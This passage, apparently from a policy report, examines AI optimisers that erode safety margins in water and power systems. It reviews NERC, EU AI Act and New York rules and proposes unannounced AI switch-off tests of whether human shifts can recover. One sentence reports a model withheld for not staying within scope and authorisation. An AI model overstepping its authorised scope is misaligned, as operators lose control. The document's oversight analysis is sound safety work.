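Going without the reserve therefore costs an expected €10.25 million a year, almost three times the price of the reserve. But the company bears only €250,000 of that, so dropping the reserve saves it a net €3.4 million a year. A manager who drops it and changes jobs after four years has an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of leaving before anything goes wrong. In that case, the accounts for those years will show a saving and no losses. The law of stretched systems can therefore operate in a company where nobody is reckless.

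The incentive to loosen the limits is weaker when the owner bears most of the loss. The owner of a gas plant loses its output when it shuts down, but most of the damage from a blackout falls on other people, some of them abroad. The cascade of April 2025 began in Spain and also cut off power in Portugal. The incentive is also weaker when the operator gives up little by keeping a margin, as with the water tank with the 23% floor.

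Regulation can encourage companies either to keep reserves or to cut them. A monopoly that may charge customers for its approved costs gains little by removing a reserve the regulator has already accepted. But many regulators encourage efficiency by letting companies keep part of any saving, which gives companies a reason to look for reserves to cut.

Few companies publish what they earn by running closer to their limits. Swissgrid's procurement costs were about 600,000 francs a day lower in 2025 than in 2024, but the savings seem to have come from better forecasts and procurement. Nothing published about the savings at the Fadhili gas plant suggests that it has less margin than before. The Swiss figure still gives an idea of how much money is involved. If a company had saved that much by using up margin, its engineers would need very good evidence to persuade it to put the margin back.

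### Binding rules

In the United States, power companies must obey reliability standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and a federal regulator, FERC, enforces. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), a guide for companies that own power stations, leaves open whether a violation caused by an AI's decision brings the same legal exposure as one caused by a person. Companies risk substantial penalties even for unintentional violations. NERC considers whether a company reported the violation itself and had a compliance programme.

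Some power stations also have contracts to deliver electricity when it is scarce. According to Mondaq, their owners face financial penalties if an AI's bids or schedules leave them unable to deliver, and FERC may investigate them for manipulating the market. This gives owners a reason to keep just enough margin to protect their own output, but not to check whether staff could run the station if the AI stopped.

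The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires effective human oversight of AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, which it classes as high-risk. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, guard against trusting it too much, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

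These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

The Act requires the AI system to halt in a safe state, but how much this helps depends on what "safe state" means. A controller that simply stops sending commands has arguably met the requirement, even if the tank above the town keeps emptying. A regulator could decide that the plant must also be in a safe state. The supplier would then have to know which plant states people can take over from, which comes close to requiring a human-recoverable envelope. The Act does not specify how much time people must have to take over.

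These duties may also not apply to an optimiser. The Act's definition of a safety component includes anything whose failure endangers people or property, which would cover a pump scheduler that can leave a town without water. But its preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure directly and are not necessary for it to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. A pump scheduler does not fit that description well. The software most likely to use up margin could therefore be exempt from the strictest duties, unless regulators or courts apply the broader definition.

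Suppliers of AI for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance. They must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but changes they planned in advance and covered in the first assessment do not count as substantial. A controller that keeps learning could therefore change a good deal without a new assessment.

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into how electricity, gas and water utilities use AI. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports that the regulators think increasing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure. The "growing dependency" is their reason for opening the inquiry and not yet a finding, because the utilities had 60 days to file their first reports. After that they must report twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York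 to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). A state official called the possible failure or misconfiguration of these systems a "new risk category". The commission will use the reports to decide what further rules it needs.

Each utility must list every use of AI in its operations and disclose its policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. Most of the known uses described in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* are far from closed-loop control. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service and inspections, and the New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data on vegetation. National Grid's use is more relevant to margin, because its software helps free up connection capacity for very large consumers. This uses existing equipment more fully, though it need not make the grid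 less safe.

Officials in other states know even less about how utilities use AI. In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator to review utilities' use of AI, including the level of human oversight of each system. They know that utilities there use AI, but the extent is not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). Arizona has asked its utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning. Mondaq found that, as of August 2026, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations.

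### Advice

NERC also publishes white papers, which power companies are free to ignore. A November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operation says that operators should have the final input on actions an AI generates. This would rule out closed-loop control if companies followed it strictly. But operators may still approve a series of individually sensible actions that together lead to a state nobody could manage without the AI. Approval may also mean little on a busy shift, as Swissgrid found with its advisory tool.

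The December 2025 principles from CISA, Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and partner agencies contain the most detailed advice, all of it voluntary. The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to have "failsafe mechanisms that revert to traditional automation or manual" for every process that uses AI. They also suggest training that helps staff keep their manual skills alongside the AI and teaches them to check its output in other ways, including with their own senses.

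The agencies also advise owners to negotiate contracts that let the operator disable AI features, and to ask whether the software can run on site without a permanent connection to the vendor. Both would help people take over, since a company can hardly switch off software that only the vendor controls.

The principles are less specific about the state of the plant. The agencies say owners should keep a record of a "known good state" so that they know when to restore the system from a backup, but a backup can restore only software, not the level in a tank. They also say owners should understand the states in which an AI can fail to give accurate results. However, people may be unable to take over from some states even when the AI is working perfectly, and the agencies do not ask owners to look for those.

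CISA and ASD's ACSC expect that, as owners gain experience, they can move software safety thresholds from fixed values to anomaly detection. An anomaly detector can catch subtler faults than a fixed limit. But if the tank has been running at 10% for a year, 10% is no longer an anomaly, while a fixed floor of 23% would still forbid it.

### A person who can intervene but cannot recover

None of these documents requires proof that the staff on duty can recover from the state in which the AI might leave the system.

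| Rule or advice | Status | What it asks for | Does it require proof of recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC reliability standards | Binding | A grid that stays within its limits | Not for the loss of an AI |
| EU AI Act | Binding from 2 December 2027 | People who can oversee, override and stop the AI | No, unless "safe state" includes the plant |
| New York's order | Binding | Reports on uses and procedures | No |
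| NERC's white paper | Advice | Operators with the final input | No |
| Principles of CISA and ASD’s ACSC | Voluntary | Human oversight, failsafes and manual skills | No |

The cheapest schedule runs the smaller water tank down to 8%. If the company had a trained operator at the desk approving every action, a stop button, a manual mode for each pump and a written procedure for losing the AI, it would have followed most of this advice and, on a narrow reading, complied with the AI Act. But if the AI and the pumps stopped at the wrong moment, the operator would have only 15 minutes to do a job that takes 90.

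Regulators have reasons to ask about people and procedures first. An inspector in any industry can check a training record or a stop button in an afternoon, while the time available for people to take over depends on the physics of each plant. Requiring a calculation for every plant would also be expensive for small companies. But the easier checks don't measure the time available, and would give the same result whether a tank was 80% or 8% full.

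### Switching the AI off without warning

An owner could test recovery directly by switching off the AI in a realistic simulator and seeing whether the normal shift can cope. The test would have four steps:

1. Choose the starting states from the AI's own records. A controller that acts every five minutes passes through 105,120 states in a year. A computer can replay each one with the AI stopped and nobody acting, and pick out those that leave the least time. Engineers should add states with unfamiliar configurations, and some with a hidden fault that the AI was masking.
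2. Give the simulator the same screens, alarms and telephones as the control room, but remove any tool that would fail along with the AI. Put the people who happen to be on the rota in front of it, including the night shift.
3. Stop the AI without telling them when or how. In some runs it should crash silently, and in others it should send plausible but wrong commands until somebody switches it off.
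4. Measure how long the shift takes to reach a stable condition, and compare this with the time available. The shift fails if the system breaks a limit first.

Average takeover times would be misleading. Suppose a state leaves operators 60 minutes to take over, and ten shifts take 38, 41, 44, 47, 52, 55, 58, 63, 71 and 88 minutes. The average is 56, so the plant appears safe, but three shifts were too late. The owner would have to keep the AI out of states that leave less than 88 minutes, or find out why the slowest shift took so long and fix the cause.

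Even ten passes out of ten would be weak evidence. If shifts failed 26% of the time, ten passes in a row would still happen about once in 20 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, an owner would need 59 passes in a row. Five teams tested once a month would provide 60 tests a year. The tests would also give the teams regular practice, which makes the cost easier to justify but means the results would not apply to teams that had stopped practising.

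A new version of the AI may choose different states, so earlier test results may not apply to it. If the vendor updated the model every month, the owner would have only five tests of each version. Mondaq describes a similar problem with NERC's cyber security standards, whose requirements for managing changes may be hard to meet when a company updates its models often.

The owner can avoid repeating the tests after every update if something other than the AI enforces the limits. The owner can then test the worst states the limits allow, whether or not the present version ever reaches them. The results remain valid after an update because the new version cannot exceed those limits. The owner would have to repeat the tests only if someone changed the limits, the equipment or the staffing, or if the update led to unfamiliar configurations within the limits. Software that pursues goals as an agent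 needs outside enforcement in any case. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 partly because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation".

The simulator's model of the plant may also be wrong, for example about how fast a valve opens. Owners could check some of its assumptions by switching off the AI in the real plant on a quiet day with plenty of margin, and timing the equipment as well as the staff. They could not safely do this in the most stressed states, which matter most.

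### What a test would change for the company

A regular test would let a regulator penalise a missing reserve before an outage. In the example at the start of this section, the company gains €3.4 million a year by dropping the reserve. If the regulator could fine it only after an outage, which has a 5% chance each year, the fine would have to be €68 million to cancel the gain. A fine of that size might bankrupt the company, and regulators might hesitate to impose it on a utility that still had to restore the supply.

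If an annual test had an 80% chance of revealing that the staff could not recover, a fine of €4.25 million would have the same effect. The company would also discover the problem while it was still cheap to fix.

Companies would have an incentive to make the test easy by choosing mild starting states or putting their best operators on duty that week. The regulator could prevent much of this by choosing the starting states from the AI's records and the test date from the staff rota. The regulator would also need engineers who understood the plant well enough to notice if the simulator was easier to control than the real plant.

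### Who already does something similar

No utility or plant seems to have published results from a test in which it switched the AI off, though companies with closed-loop AI may run such tests privately. Neither Google's account of its cooling controller nor Yokogawa's account of the Yokkaichi plant includes measurements of recovery from the most difficult states the AI leaves the equipment in.

Grid operators already run a similar test for a different failure, the loss of their main control centre. NERC's binding standard EOP-008 requires them to have a plan for that loss and to be able to get backup functions fully working within two hours. They must test the plan every year and record how long the switch took. The test measures part of the time people would need to take over. However, the standard does not require operators to start from the state that leaves the least time, so a company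 could pass on a mild spring morning and learn little about an evening peak in January.

American nuclear power stations go further, requiring their licensed operators to pass an operating test every year, normally in a simulator that reproduces their own plant's control room. The operators know the test is coming but not which faults it will include. Each plant earns enough to pay for this, and the risk of a catastrophic accident justifies the expense. A small water company could not afford a simulator of that quality, but it could calculate how long the water in its tank would last from the lowest level the AI had let it reach. It could then send someone to the pumping station one night without notice to see how long it took to start the pump.

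Regulators could ask for the results without first writing a new safety standard. New York's utilities already have to report every six months. For each AI with closed-loop control, the commission could also ask for the shortest time available in the past six months and the time the slowest shift took to recover in a drill. A utility that did not know would at least have to report that.
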